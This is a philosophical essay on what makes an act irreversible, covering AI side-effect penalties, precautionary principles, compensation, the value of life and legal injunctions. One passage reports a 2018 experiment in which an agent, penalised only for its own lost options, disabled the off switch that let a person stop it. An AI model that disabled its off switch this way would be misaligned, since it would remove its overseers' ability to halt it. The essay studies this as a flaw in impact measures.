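The formula treats any two states as different if their descriptions differ, so its results depend on how people describe the states. In *Reversible changes*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) gives the example of a robot that takes the fastest route to its destination by running through a shallow pool, kicking a bucket of water into it. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the water in the pool. If people care only about having roughly a bucketful of water, the robot can reverse the act by refilling the bucket. If they need the original balance of salts for an industrial process, reversing the act will take a lot of work. If the water came from the last bath a woman's husband took before he died, nobody can reverse the act.

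The robot's movements are the same each time. To decide whether it has done something irreversible, we must already have some idea of which differences people care about. Armstrong anticipates the reply that the robot should leave the bucket alone. Almost every action makes some difference that someone could mind, so a robot that followed this rule everywhere would do nothing.

Under his post, two people suggested ways to avoid consulting human preferences. Michael Cohen thought that a measure based on many possible goals would penalize spilling water more if the water was expensive to recreate. Donald Hobson proposed looking at later effects, such as whether the wrong salt balance would make a reactor explode. Either suggestion might protect the industrial water, which is valuable because of what people can do with it. But the widow's bath water has no further use and affects nothing else,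 so both would give a robot little reason to spare it.

In the same discussion, Krakovna conceded that the measure needs some information about what people value and explained where it would go. If the robot is on its way to put out a fire, its designers can lower the weight on the penalty, so that reaching the fire matters more than the bucket. If the water in the bucket is precious, they can give more weight to the states in which it is still there. The 2018 paper had already suggested weighting states this way and learning the weights from human feedback. Krakovna added that a robot might infer some of these preferences from how people have arranged their surroundings. She thought the measure would still be useful if it needed less information about human preferences than a complete account of them would. Armstrong answered that they then fully agreed, since people with very different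 values can agree on what counts as a small impact.

This seems the right position for the two of them to settle on, but it makes the account less attractive. Counting options seemed to offer a way to recognise irreversible acts without first deciding what is valuable. Weighting the options requires that decision. For example, whoever sets the weight for the bath water has to know about the husband.

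### Whose choices count

Some of the same researchers later gave the measure a firmer rationale. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) argues that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. An agent that has broken a vase cannot later put flowers in it. The paper therefore proposes rewarding the agent for staying able to do possible future tasks, except those that would have become impossible anyway. In environments without randomness, this reward gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability.

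In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues also criticize the stepwise baseline. In their example, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent incurs the penalty for the vase as soon as it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door again. After that, the vase would break by default, so the agent has no incentive to close the door. The researchers recommend comparing the outcome with what would have happened had the agent done nothing from the start. That baseline also has a problem, however, because some of the agents in 2018 put the rescued vase back on the belt when it was used.

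In a puzzle with two boxes, an agent rewarded only for being able to return to the starting state left both boxes stuck, while the agent with future tasks left neither stuck. With three boxes, the exact version of the future-task method ran out of memory, but an approximate version caused about one side effect per attempt, compared with three for an agent that had no such incentive.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, object that several of these methods, including both of Krakovna's, consider only how an agent's actions affect its own future abilities. They propose basing part of the agent's reward on how well others can expect to do afterwards. In one of their examples, an agent takes a tool from a shared shed and carries it around for its entire shift, long after it has stopped needing it. The agent's own options are unaffected, but nobody else can use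 the tool. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises the same objection to the future-task method. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) classifies the actions of software agents by what can be restored or compensated afterwards.

In one of the 2018 experiments, a person could end the agent's work with an off switch, which the agent could disable. When Krakovna and colleagues penalised only lost options and used the do-nothing baseline, the agent disabled the switch. This kept the agent's own options open, and the formula did not count the person's lost ability to stop it.

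The same question arises for the valley, where the figures describe the government's choices and gains. If a family farms there, their eviction counts only as far as the government includes it in the 10, and the table omits the family's own choices. Counting everyone's options could repair this, and for many purposes that would be a great improvement.

Measuring irreversibility by the options an act closes off counts lost choices rather than harms. Suppose a government permits a year of air pollution that kills two hundred people, then bans the pollution. The government can choose among the same policies as before, so by its own options the permission was reversible. If we include the victims' options, their deaths count as a very large loss of choices. But an infant who died would have had few choices to make for years, and a man already confined to bed might have had few left. It would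 be strange to think that this made either death easier to reverse.

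## Harms that cannot be restored

On the harm account, an act is irreversible if it leaves someone, or something valuable, worse off than the baseline and nobody can restore what it damaged. An infant's death and a bedridden man's death may remove very different numbers of choices, but both are irreversible harms because nobody can bring either person back. The neighbour who returned the violin unharmed did nothing irreversible in this sense, although he cannot change what he did on Monday. If the violin was your grandmother's and it burned, he did something irreversible.

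### Treaties and glossaries

Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), states facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The United Nations' *Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1992), adopted a month earlier, contains almost the same clause, but with "should" where the declaration has "shall". Neither text defines "irreversible".

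Both clauses rule out one excuse for delay without requiring anyone to act. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, this makes the Rio wording weaker than the 1998 Wingspread statement, in which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists agreed that people should take precautions against threats of harm to health or the environment. They did not single out irreversible harm. Turner and Hartzell, in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, argue that the principle is vague and ambiguous in all its forms.

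Buhr and colleagues build on Manson, who asked two questions about each of his three senses of "irreversible": what kinds of things it applies to, and whether it only describes them or partly evaluates them. The second question matters here because calling something a harm already evaluates it. In thermodynamics the word is neutral. Almost every real process is irreversible, including stirring milk into tea, and the word doesn't imply that anyone is harmed. Buhr and colleagues found that environmental researchers generally use it for changes they consider undesirable. They call it a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" does. Among 319 further articles that used the word only in passing, 38.1% contained a warning. Readers of such articles could easily think the word reports only a measurement when it also expresses a judgement.

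The glossaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change come closer to a neutral definition because they compare recovery time with another length of time, but they count only recovery through natural processes. Suppose a polluted lake would take five hundred years to clear by itself, but engineers could clean it in five. For someone interested in the next fifty years, the pollution is irreversible by the panel's latest definition but reversible on the harm account, provided someone funds the cleanup.

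Whether a harm counts as irreversible also depends on how far ahead people look. Buhr and colleagues cite two influential studies of climate tipping points that distinguish a "political time horizon" of less than a century from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. Some climate scientists use an even weaker definition of the word. Under one from 2014, a change is irreversible if the system does not recover when the pressure on it falls back below the level that tipped it, even if a larger reduction might restore it. Another group of researchers introduced the phrase "permanently irreversible" to mark a stronger kind of change. Buhr and colleagues call irreversibility relative when it depends on the timescale, and categorical when no return is possible at all, as with extinction.

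### Permanent harms and serious harms

Taken literally, the "or" in "serious or irreversible" extends the clause to permanent damage of any size, even trivial damage such as the loss of a wisdom tooth. Harm can also be serious without being permanent, as when someone is gravely ill for three years and then recovers completely. Sunstein therefore argues that an irreversible change calls for special precautions only if it is for the worse and reaches a certain size. The permanent loss of a tiny forest with no wildlife would not qualify, nor would a minuscule permanent rise in global temperature. Similarly, American courts grant injunctions only if the harm a plaintiff fears is serious as well as irreparable.

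This suggests that permanence might matter only because it makes a harm bigger. Sunstein considers this view, on which irreversibility is "a kind of amplifier". A special principle for irreversible harms would then be part of a general principle for large ones. The bioethicist David Resnik's version of the precautionary principle has this structure, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He recommends reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats, and treats reversibility as one factor in how serious a threat is.

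The amplifier view is easier to test if we pretend that we can score how well a person's life is going at each moment. Let $b(t)$ be the score she would have had at time $t$ without the harm, $a(t)$ her actual score, and $T$ the end of the life she would otherwise have had. The size of the harm is the gap between the two scores, added up over time:

$$H = \int_0^T \big(b(t) - a(t)\big)\,dt$$

Permanence increases $H$ only by making the gap last longer. If the missing tooth lowers her score by 0.01 for fifty years, the total is 0.5, compared with 18 if the illness lowers it by 6 for three years.

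A permanent numbness in one hand that lowers her score by 0.5 for the remaining thirty-six years of her life also adds up to 18, the same total as the illness. If permanence mattered separately, the numbness would have to be the worse harm. It might be worse, because she can't look forward to getting better and has less in reserve if she injures the other hand. Pols and Romijn argue similarly that an irreversible harm often leaves a community less able to resist or recover from the next one. But these are further losses, and once we include them in the calculation, the numbness no longer comes to 18. The same goes for quasi-option value. As far as wellbeing is concerned, the amplifier view seems right to measure permanence by how much wellbeing people lose through it.

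The size and duration of people's loss is a less convincing measure of harm for things that they value for their own sake. Suppose one thief locks a painting in a vault that nobody will ever open, and another burns a painting just as good. Viewers permanently lose the same amount in both cases. Many people would still think the burning was worse, because the locked painting still exists. The difference must then come from the destruction of the painting itself.

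### The loss before restoration

A complete cure reduces the gap between the patient's two scores to zero from the day she recovers, but it does not give back the 18 points she lost over three years. If her later years go better than they would have without the illness, they might compensate her for those points, but they would not restore them.

Every harm that lasts for any time therefore has a part that nobody can restore. The same is true of Sunstein's delayed oil project. No harm would then be fully reversible, which threatens to make the harm account as indiscriminate as the deed account. Defenders of the harm account can answer by specifying what they mean to restore. A man who spends twenty years in prison for a crime he did not commit regains his freedom when he is released, but not the years he lost, so his loss of freedom was reversible even though most of the harm was not. After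 a ten-minute power cut, the part that cannot be restored is negligible.

Others can also suffer permanent harm during the interval. Buhr and colleagues give the example of melting ice sheets and glaciers. The ice may return over geological time, so a geologist could call the melting reversible. But if species die out in the meantime, anyone who relies on that description when deciding what to do treats those species as dispensable.

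### Better than before, or better than otherwise

The earlier state is a poor baseline for harms that prevent improvement. If a girl's guardians keep her from all schooling between the ages of five and twelve, she can still do at twelve everything she could do at five. By that baseline she has lost nothing, but she is far behind where she would have been and may never catch up completely.

Comparing the outcome with what would have happened otherwise resolves this case, but it works less well when the damage would have happened anyway. Pols and Romijn imagine that the last tigers are about to kill the last antelopes, and that you could save the antelopes only by killing the tigers. One species will disappear whatever you do, so irreversibility gives you no reason to prefer either choice. They conclude that the idea is useful when an act departs from a fairly stable state of affairs. That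 is sensible advice for making decisions, but the antelopes' extinction would be just as permanent if it were unavoidable. The baseline measures how much difference an act made, not whether anyone can restore what was lost.

The baseline for restoring an ecosystem can also change. The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston III proposed that we should not disturb an ecosystem in a way that we could not later "put it back as it was". In a warming climate, the trees that grew in a forest a century ago may no longer survive there. According to one article in the review by Buhr and colleagues, returning ecosystems to historical conditions may be impossible for this reason. The forest would have changed even if nobody had felled it, and ecologists can only estimate how. Strictly applied, Rolston's maxim could require that we be able to restore a forest that would have disappeared even if people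 had left it alone.

### Perfect copies

The Australian philosopher Robert Elliot asked in "Faking Nature" (1982) whether a restoration that succeeds by every test would bring back everything of value. He had in mind mining companies that want to dig up dunes for minerals and promise to put back the sand and plants. Their promise depends on what he called the restoration thesis, that recreating something of equal value later makes up for destroying the original.

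Elliot compares this with art forgery. Someone promises you a Vermeer and gives you an exact replica of one that no longer exists. You can't see any difference, but you are disappointed, and Elliot thinks you have reason to be. In another of his examples, you treasure a carved object until you discover that the carver used the bone of a person killed for the purpose. In both cases the object's history affects its value even though it makes no visible difference. Elliot argues that the same is true of wild places, which people value partly for their unbroken connection with a past that nobody designed. He doesn't claim that everything natural is good, and he accepts that replanted dunes are better than a hole in the ground, but he thinks they lack part of the value of the old ones.

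Sunstein takes up a similar thought in his second conception of irreversibility, using an example from the political theorist Robert Goodin. People may value a wild river for its origins and history, so an artificial watercourse would not be an adequate substitute. Sunstein considers such a loss irreversible because something qualitatively distinctive has been permanently lost. In his view, anyone who thinks of a beach, a friendship and a child as equivalent to various sums of money misunderstands all of them. He calls such goods incommensurable, meaning that people do not value them along a single scale. He does not mean that they are infinitely valuable, since parents take some precautions to protect their children and decide against others. He also accepts that no particular policy follows from this conception, because precautions can destroy distinctive goods too.

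However, the difference in kind between money and other goods cannot fully explain why some harms cannot be restored. Parents who lose a child do not get her back by having another, even though a second child is the same kind of good, because the first child's value belongs to her in particular. And a friendship is as distinctive as any beach, yet two friends who quarrel can recover it when they make up a year later.

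The political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended this way of valuing things in "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011). He argued that we have reason to keep existing valuable things even when we could replace them with slightly better ones. Someone who would always make the exchange cares about the amount of value in the world and treats each thing as a container for it. Cohen also described a more personal attachment, to an eraser he had owned for decades and would not have wanted to swap for a new one. On his view, a large enough improvement can justify a loss, but something valuable is still lost. This explains why burning the painting seems worse than locking it away.

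It seems that a thing can be irreplaceable without being unique. If a violin exactly like your grandmother's turned up in a shop, hers would no longer be the only one, but you would have just as much reason to want hers back. Gwen Bradford's "Uniqueness, Intrinsic Value, and Reasons" (2023) examines a difficulty with the value of uniqueness. A stamp seems more valuable for being the only one of its kind, and we normally have some reason to bring about what is more valuable, so someone who owned the only two copies would seem to have a reason to burn one. Cohen's view avoids this consequence because it gives the owner a reason to keep both.

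One could reply that a thing's origin matters only to people who know or care about it. If the mining company rebuilds the dunes perfectly and tells no one, every later visitor will have the same experiences as before, and it is hard to say which of them is worse off.

The part about knowledge is easier to answer. When the owner of the replica learns the truth, he would say that he had been cheated from the start, even while he was happily looking at the painting. The part about caring is harder. A person who wanted only something beautiful to look at would have lost nothing by getting the replica. If nobody had ever cared whether dunes were original, Elliot would have to show that their origin gave them value anyway, and his most persuasive examples all involve people who do care. So the reply seems at least half right about dunes and paintings. It makes the loss depend on people's attachments,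 though these are common and often deep. It also leaves out the animals that the mining killed, which gain nothing from new dunes that may support as many lizards as the old ones.

### What makes death unrecoverable

Epicurus denied that death harms the person who dies, because while we exist death is not there, and once it is there we no longer exist. If he was right, death is permanent but harms only the survivors. The usual answer is that death is bad for people because of the life it takes from them. Thomas Nagel defended this answer in "Death" (1970) by imagining an intelligent adult whom a brain injury reduces to the condition of a contented infant. The man does not mind his condition, but we think he has suffered a great misfortune, and explaining why requires comparing his life with the one he would otherwise have had. We have to judge the harm of death by the same comparison, since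 a dead person has no wellbeing to compare with what came before.

The size of a harm is separate from its permanence. A dying man who loses one day of life suffers a much smaller harm than a child who loses seventy years, but both deaths are equally irreversible.

One obstacle to recovery is physical. When a person's heart stops, brain cells begin to die within minutes, and their death destroys the structure that carried the person's memories, abilities and character. Nobody knows how to rebuild that structure. In Pols and Romijn's terms, the change is universally irreversible, meaning that all of humanity together could not reverse it. Large-scale deforestation is often only locally irreversible, because a village cannot repair it but an international effort could.

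This obstacle depends on what people can do. Doctors now revive some patients whom earlier doctors would have given up for dead. Under the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model American statute from 1980, death requires the "irreversible" cessation either of circulation and breathing or of all functions of the entire brain. The neurologist James Bernat distinguishes irreversible from permanent cessation. Suppose a patient has refused resuscitation and her heart stops. After a few minutes it will not restart by itself, and nobody will try to restart it, so the cessation is permanent. It is not yet irreversible, because for a little longer doctors might succeed if they tried. In practice doctors often declare death at the earlier point, and Bernat defends this because permanent cessation soon becomes irreversible.

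The second obstacle is that, on the ordinary view, even a perfect duplicate of the dead man, with all his memories, would be somebody else. His family might never notice, but the man would still have lost his life, whether or not anyone else knew or cared. The deflationary reply therefore looks much weaker here than it did for the dunes. Derek Parfit disagreed with the ordinary view, arguing in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that identity is not what matters in survival, and that being destroyed and replicated would be about as good as living on. If he was right, death is unrecoverable only because nobody has the information needed to make the replica.

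Even bringing back the man himself would not restore everything. Lazarus had been in his tomb for four days, and he did not get those days back. Someone revived after seventy years might find that his children had died of old age. He would be alive again, but he would still have missed the rest of the life he was living when he died.

A government that bans deadly air pollution can return the death rate to what it was before the pollution. The benefit to the people whose lives the ban saves may be as large as the original harm, but none of it goes to those who died before the ban.

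## Losses that cannot be made good by compensation

On the compensation account, a consequence is irreversible in the sense that matters only if nobody compensates for the loss. Lasting damage therefore doesn't count as irreversible if the people it harmed end up judging themselves no worse off.

This fits much of everyday life. When a burst pipe ruins a carpet and the insurer pays for another, the owner thinks no more about it, although the old carpet is gone for good.

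A loss can be uncompensated without being impossible to compensate, as when an insurer has not yet paid the owner. Economists have argued for decades about a test that treats losses that could be compensated as if they had been.

### Payments that nobody makes

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks each looked for a way to judge policies that help some people and hurt others. A policy is an improvement under what economists now call the Kaldor–Hicks test if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. The test appealed to economists because they could add up what each gain or loss was worth in money to the person affected, without comparing one person's wellbeing with another's.

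Suppose a reservoir is worth $3 million to a city but floods fifty farms, and each farmer would need $40,000 to be no worse off. The city could compensate them all for $2 million and keep $1 million, leaving no one worse off. If the city instead keeps the whole $3 million, each farmer is $40,000 worse off, but the reservoir still passes the test because the city could have compensated them.

Hicks hoped that if governments applied the test to many policies over many years, nearly everyone would end up better off. But the farmers would then depend on later policies for compensation, and a farmer who died first, or who lost every time, would get nothing.

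Broome (1978), in *Trying to Value a Life*, thought that most people by then recognised the Kaldor–Hicks compensation test as invalid unless the gainers really pay. The US Environmental Protection Agency still relied on it in 2023, when it revised its social cost of carbon, an estimate of the damage that each extra tonne of carbon dioxide does. The agency valued people's lives by what they would pay to protect them, and cited the test to justify not adjusting for who gains and who loses. Broome (2024), in *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*, replies that the test was already discredited 70 years ago. Without an adjustment, a life counts for more where people can afford to pay more to protect it. He would rather compare people's wellbeing openly, and suggests using a healthy year of life as a unit that is worth roughly the same to everybody.

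The farmers gain nothing from the fact that the city could have paid them, but it would be odd to call their loss irreversible when the city could end it tomorrow by writing fifty cheques. The compensation account is more plausible if it reserves "irreversible" for losses that cannot be compensated and treats the farmers' loss as an unpaid debt. A farmer's loss can still become irreversible if he dies before he is paid, because no cheque can then leave him as well off as he would have been.

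### What counts as full compensation

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) says that something fully compensates a person for a loss if it makes him no worse off than he would have been without the loss. Economists express this as the victim being indifferent between having both the loss and the payment and having neither.

The baseline in this definition is the state that would have existed without the act, and Nozick admits that he ignores the general difficulties of working out what that state is. He does discuss whether victims must try to limit their losses. Suppose that after the fire you could have hired a violin for $300 and played your concerts, but you cancelled them and lost $5,000 in fees. Nozick tentatively answers that the neighbour owes you what a reasonably prudent person would have lost, so he owes you $300 for the concerts.

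He also asks when the victim has to be indifferent. If the test applies at the time of payment, a wrongdoer could save money by delaying, because people get used to their losses. Someone who loses a leg might need an enormous sum to feel no worse off that month and much less five years later. Applying the test soon after the loss removes the incentive to delay, but the wrongdoer then pays for some grief that the victim may no longer feel.

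The definition leaves open whether some payment is always enough. To see how there might not be one, suppose that a woman's wellbeing depends on her wealth $w$, in dollars, as follows:

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-w/50{,}000}$$

Each extra dollar does less for her than the one before, and however rich she becomes, her score never reaches 1. She has $50,000, which gives her a score of about 0.632, so more money can add at most 0.368. Now suppose that someone injures her in a way that lowers her score by $L$ and has no effect on what money does for her. The payment $x$ that leaves her no worse off is

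$$x = -50{,}000\,\ln\left(e^{-1} - L\right) - 50{,}000$$

| Loss of wellbeing | Full compensation |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about $15,900 |
| 0.2 | about $39,200 |
| 0.3 | about $84,500 |
| 0.36 | about $192,200 |
| 0.4 | no sum is enough |

The required payment rises ever more steeply as the loss approaches 0.368, and no payment is enough for a loss beyond that point. Such a loss need not be infinitely bad, however. A loss of 0.4 is only twice as bad as a loss of 0.2, and something other than money, such as a reconciliation with her brother, might make up for it. It is also smaller than the combined loss of three people who each lose 0.2, although $39,200 would fully compensate any one of them. A rescuer who could prevent either her injury or all three of theirs might reasonably choose theirs, at least if nobody was going to be paid.

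The result depends on assuming a ceiling on how much good money can do. If the benefit of money instead followed a logarithmic curve, which flattens but never stops rising, some sum would compensate for every finite loss, though some of these sums would exceed all the money in the world. So the example proves only that a finite loss can be beyond any payment. How many real losses are like this depends on how much good money does people, and Nozick says only that some injuries may not be compensable.

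The amount needed to compensate someone also depends on their wealth. By the same formula, someone with no money would need only about $25,500 to make up for a loss of 0.4. The poorer person's injury is just as serious, since both people lose 0.4, but the same amount of money helps them more. Measuring harms by the cost of compensating for them therefore tends to undervalue harms to the poor.

### The same ends or different ones

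Indifference is a test of how well off someone is overall, and Robert Goodin thinks this hides a difference between two ways of compensating people. Sometimes we replace the means they were using, so that they can carry on with what they were doing. At other times we can only help them pursue different ends that they would find equally satisfying.

The city could give one of the farmers whose land was flooded another farm with equally good soil. Or it could give him enough money to retire to the coast, where he has never wanted to live but, we can suppose, would be just as happy. By the indifference test, either counts as full compensation. But if he moves to the coast he is no longer a farmer, and the city has in effect chosen which of his purposes he will give up. Goodin argues that people care about particular projects as well as their overall satisfaction, so a person whose life has been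 changed may be no worse off overall and still have a complaint.

So the compensation account can be satisfied even when the victim has permanently lost something he cared about, especially if it was irreplaceable to him. A defender could reply that the calculation should include the farmer's attachment to farming from the start. If that attachment is strong enough, no pension will leave him indifferent. This reply answers Goodin when people have strong attachments and know about them when they judge the offer. It is less convincing if the farmer would come to prefer the coast only after living there for some years, because his indifference would then result partly from what the city did to him.

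### The price of a life

Death is the hardest test for the account. Broome pointed out in 1978 that if a person is about to die immediately and can't leave money to anyone, no finite sum could compensate him, because money is of no use to the dead. If the value of a loss is the payment that would compensate the loser, the monetary value of his life is infinite. A planner who took this literally would reject any project that kills anyone, even one that relieved great suffering for millions of people, and Broome thinks that cannot be right.

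The economist E. J. Mishan had tried to avoid this result by pricing the risk of death. Governments seldom know in advance whom a project will kill, and people accept small risks for modest sums. In the example above, the woman with $50,000 would accept about $5,800 to face a 10% chance of losing 0.4. Officials can add up such sums for everyone at risk and treat the total as the cost of the deaths.

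Broome replies that Mishan's method takes advantage of people's ignorance. He imagines a proposal to close the only treatment centre for a rare disease that is fatal without treatment. If a government laboratory has the test results but hasn't told the people tested, the government can buy their agreement cheaply. If it told them first, those with the disease would refuse any sum. The method could also count killing one known person as worse than killing a thousand people nobody can yet identify. And if people ignore risks as small as one in ten million, killing five people at random in a country of fifty million could count as having no cost.

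His argument is persuasive about compensation. If the woman takes the $5,800 and is then unlucky, she has gained 0.04 and lost 0.4. The money was a fair price for the risk, but it does not make good the loss. There may still be reasons to use such prices to decide how much to spend on safer roads, when everyone faces similar risks and everyone benefits. But those reasons concern which risks to run, and they do not show that a motorist who dies has been compensated.

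Broome has a simple solution to the planner's problem. If a project passes the test and the gainers do compensate the losers, nobody loses by it, so it is good. If it fails, we learn only that somebody will lose, and a project that harms some people may still be worth doing. He compares money with roses. No number of roses would compensate people for most serious losses, but nobody would infer that those losses are infinitely bad. Roses are a poor measure of them. Money is a better one, but he thinks it cannot measure matters of life and death.

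Broome rules out bequests, which makes his case easier. A father might accept certain death in exchange for an operation that saves his daughter. He would prefer what happened to the alternative, even though he is not alive to enjoy it. Whether he is "no worse off" depends on whether that means getting what he most wanted or having as good a life. The indifference test suggests the first meaning and ordinary talk of harm suggests the second, so even in this case the account needs a fuller explanation of what it measures.

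### What courts call irreparable

Judges must often choose between awarding money and ordering someone to stop. English courts of law mostly awarded money, while separate courts of equity could issue orders. A plaintiff could turn to equity only if the law offered no adequate remedy. Most American states have merged the two kinds of court, but Bray (2015) explains in *The Supreme Court and the New Equity* that the division between their remedies survived. Under the irreparable-injury rule, a court should refuse an injunction if damages would be enough.

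The rule applies both to final injunctions and to preliminary ones, which last until the court has decided the case. Before granting a preliminary injunction, according to a 2023 essay by Eric Brooks, a federal court considers how likely the plaintiff is to win, whether she would suffer irreparable harm without the order, how the order would affect both sides, and where the public interest lies. The legal scholar John Leubsdorf proposed a way to combine these considerations, and Judge Richard Posner turned it into a formula. The court should grant the order if

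$$p \times H_p > (1 - p) \times H_d$$

where $p$ is the probability that the plaintiff will win, $H_p$ is the irreparable harm she would suffer without the order, and $H_d$ is the irreparable harm the defendant would suffer with it. If she has a 40% chance of winning and stands to lose 10 while he stands to lose 5, the court compares 4 with 3 and grants the order. Harm that a later award of damages could make good does not count for either side.

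Brooks thinks the formula should not combine the legal merits with a weighing of harms. Legislators already weighed those harms when they wrote the law, so a judge who weighs them again is partly replacing the law with her own policy. Brooks would have judges consider the legal merits and, instead of asking whether a loss can be compensated, ask how much room each order leaves them to change course later.

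In *The Death of the Irreparable Injury Rule* (1991), Douglas Laycock argued that the rule has no real effect on what judges decide. Judges treat money as adequate only if the plaintiff can use it to replace what she lost, and people rarely go to court for an injunction over something they could buy again. On this description, courts ask for something closer to restoration, or at least for a replacement of means in Goodin's sense, instead of using the indifference test.

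Laycock's claim has held up unevenly. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent dispute, the US Supreme Court told judges to consider irreparable injury, among other factors, before granting even a permanent injunction. Bray counts eleven cases over about fifteen years in which the Court insisted on the old distinction between remedies. But Brooks cites research finding that *eBay* changed few results outside patent law and that state courts mostly ignored it. The irreparable injury rule still seems to matter in the Supreme Court's opinions, but much less elsewhere.

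Sunstein justifies the preliminary injunction differently. He argues that some harms count as irreparable because they are irreversible, and that an injunction accepts some loss to keep things as they are while the court learns more. The government does the same when it preserves its valley until the botanists finish their survey. He extends the idea beyond the environment to free speech, privacy and discrimination.

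This fits cases about forests well, but a loss can be irreversible or irreparable without being both. An ordinary violin that has burned is gone for good, yet damages are adequate because the owner can buy another. Conversely, a worker whose employer withholds her wages has lost only money, but if the employer will be bankrupt before the trial, damages are useless to her and a court may have reason to act early.

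A financial loss can also be irreparable when nobody is liable to compensate for it. In 2022 the Supreme Court suspended a federal rule that required many employers to have their workers vaccinated or tested for COVID-19. Employers and states said the rule would cost them billions of dollars that they could never recover, while the government said it would save more than 6,500 lives. The Court declined to weigh the costs against the lives, saying that was for elected officials to do. Money could have made good the employers' losses if someone had been liable to pay it, but it could not have made good any deaths the rule would have prevented.

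An injunction can itself cause losses that nobody makes good. *Sunstein on Irreparability, Irreversibility, and Injunctions* (2018), a commentary on Sunstein's article, notes that American courts limit a defendant's recovery for a mistaken injunction to the bond the plaintiff posted. If a firm loses $5 million because of an injunction that the court later withdraws, and the bond was $1 million, the firm bears the other $4 million.

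### Whether harm to a business is ever irreparable

Some economists doubt that commercial harm belongs in this category. In *Is Harm Ever Irreparable?*, a lecture on patent disputes, Sidak (2017) considers several possible meanings of "irreparable harm". Courts usually mean harm that nobody can measure. In a 2006 case against Microsoft, the company z4 argued that there was no way to calculate how successful it would have been if Microsoft had not infringed its patent. Sidak finds this hard to believe when computing is cheap and data are abundant, especially as courts routinely accept approximate estimates of damages.

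A harm might instead be irreparable because it exceeds everything the wrongdoer owns. Sidak answers that bankruptcy law makes the victim a creditor, who may even take over the firm. He mentions a California company that won a billion-dollar trade secrets verdict and settled for damages, a share in the firm that took the secrets, and the removal of that firm's chief executive. Taking over the firm helps less when it is worth little. A victim who loses $10 million and receives a company worth $2 million is still $8 million short.

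In the remaining case, the wrong destroys value instead of moving it from one party to another. If an infringer takes $5 million of a patent holder's profits, a court can order the infringer to hand the money over. But if inventors respond to widespread infringement by giving up their research, consumers never get the products, and no one has a matching gain that a court could order them to hand over. Sidak accepts that this can justify an injunction.

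He also offers a conjecture, without direct evidence, about why courts prefer to say that they cannot measure harm. Suppose the patent holder would have accepted no less than $10 million for a licence and the infringer would have paid no more than $7 million. A judge who awards $10 million has to name a price the infringer would never have agreed to, and may find it more comfortable to call the harm immeasurable and order the infringer to stop.

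Lichtman (2007) similarly observes in *Irreparable Benefits* that courts treat bankruptcy and restraints on a person's employment as irreparable, though some amount of money would usually compensate the victim, because the court does not know how much. He adds that a mistaken ruling can also give someone a gain that no later judgment can fully remove, as when a firm spends the months before trial doing research that the patent should have prevented. The compensation account does not cover such gains because it is limited to losses.

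Sidak and Lichtman are right that uncertainty about the right sum does not make a loss incompensable, though it is a good reason for a court to prefer an injunction. Their argument is strongest for a company whose shareholders care only about its profits. For a woman who runs the bakery her grandmother founded, the profits may be the smaller part of what she loses when a rival drives her out of business, and a better model of the bread market would not help a court value the rest.

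### Whom the money reaches

Payments that go to the wrong people are also a problem for the compensation account. A factory poisons a river and pays a fine to the treasury, while the fishermen downstream get nothing. A settlement may reach the lawyers and the village council but not the families who moved away, and reparations between states can also fail to reach the people harmed. A defender of the account would answer that the test applies to each person separately, so if the fishermen are worse off, their loss is uncompensated, however much the factory has paid. That is right in principle, but it means that a large public payment is very weak evidence that the people harmed have been compensated.

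Sometimes the person owed compensation no longer exists. A court may order payments to a dead man's wife and children, which can make up for some of their own losses. Nozick suggests a way for the victim himself to benefit. If the law promised $2 million to the estate of anyone killed by a certain activity, people could sell their right to that payment while they were alive. Someone facing a risk of one in ten thousand could sell it for up to $200. Nozick accepts that this would not fully compensate anyone who died. Children who die before they can impose similar risks on others do especially badly under any such scheme. The defender can accept both points, since the account already classes death as an incompensable loss, as most people would want it to.

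The more worrying objection is that, if full compensation leaves nothing to reverse, anyone would seem free to take what he likes as long as he pays afterwards. One of Nozick's reasons for not allowing this is that it would be unfair. Suppose the neighbour would give up to $500 to borrow your violin for a week and you would accept as little as $100. If he takes it and pays you $100, you are no worse off, but he keeps the entire benefit of the exchange. If he had asked first, you might have agreed on $300.

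Nozick also gives fear as a reason to forbid assaults even when the attacker can pay. A man might think it worth breaking his arm in a fall for $2,000 in damages. But if an attacker warns that he may break the man's arm next month and will pay him $2,000 if he does, the man will spend the month jumping at noises. He will be afraid even if the payment is more than enough, because people fear the pain itself, not the pain and the payment together. Other people will be afraid too, and most of them will receive nothing because nobody will attack them. Nozick admits that this explanation would be shallow if people who grew up among such attacks would get used to them.

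The account doesn't have to say that compensation makes an act permissible. In *Theories of compensation*, Goodin (2010) distinguishes three kinds of policy: those a society may carry out without compensating anyone, such as closing an unsafe factory, those it may carry out only if it pays compensation, and those it may not carry out even then. A defender can accept these distinctions and say that the account is about what remains to be made good, not about what people may do. But victims of wrongs often want more than a return to their old level of wellbeing. If the neighbour pawned your violin every month, but always returned it with enough money in the case to make you no worse off, you would still ask for your key back so that the neighbour couldn't take it again.

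## What an act shows about the agent's values

If a neighbour kept pawning your violin, you would want your key back even if he always compensated you, because you had learned how he treats you when he expects not to be caught. On the signal account, nobody can undo your having learned this.

People mean several things when they say an act shows what someone values. The pawning expresses an attitude towards you, roughly that your ownership needn't get in his way. It is also evidence of what he might do with your spare key or your parcels. Once you know about it, it changes your relationship, because he has treated you as someone he may use like this and has not taken that back. He can't change what he did that Monday or the attitude he acted on, but later conduct can outweigh the evidence, and an apology can sometimes settle matters between you.

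### The attitude in the act

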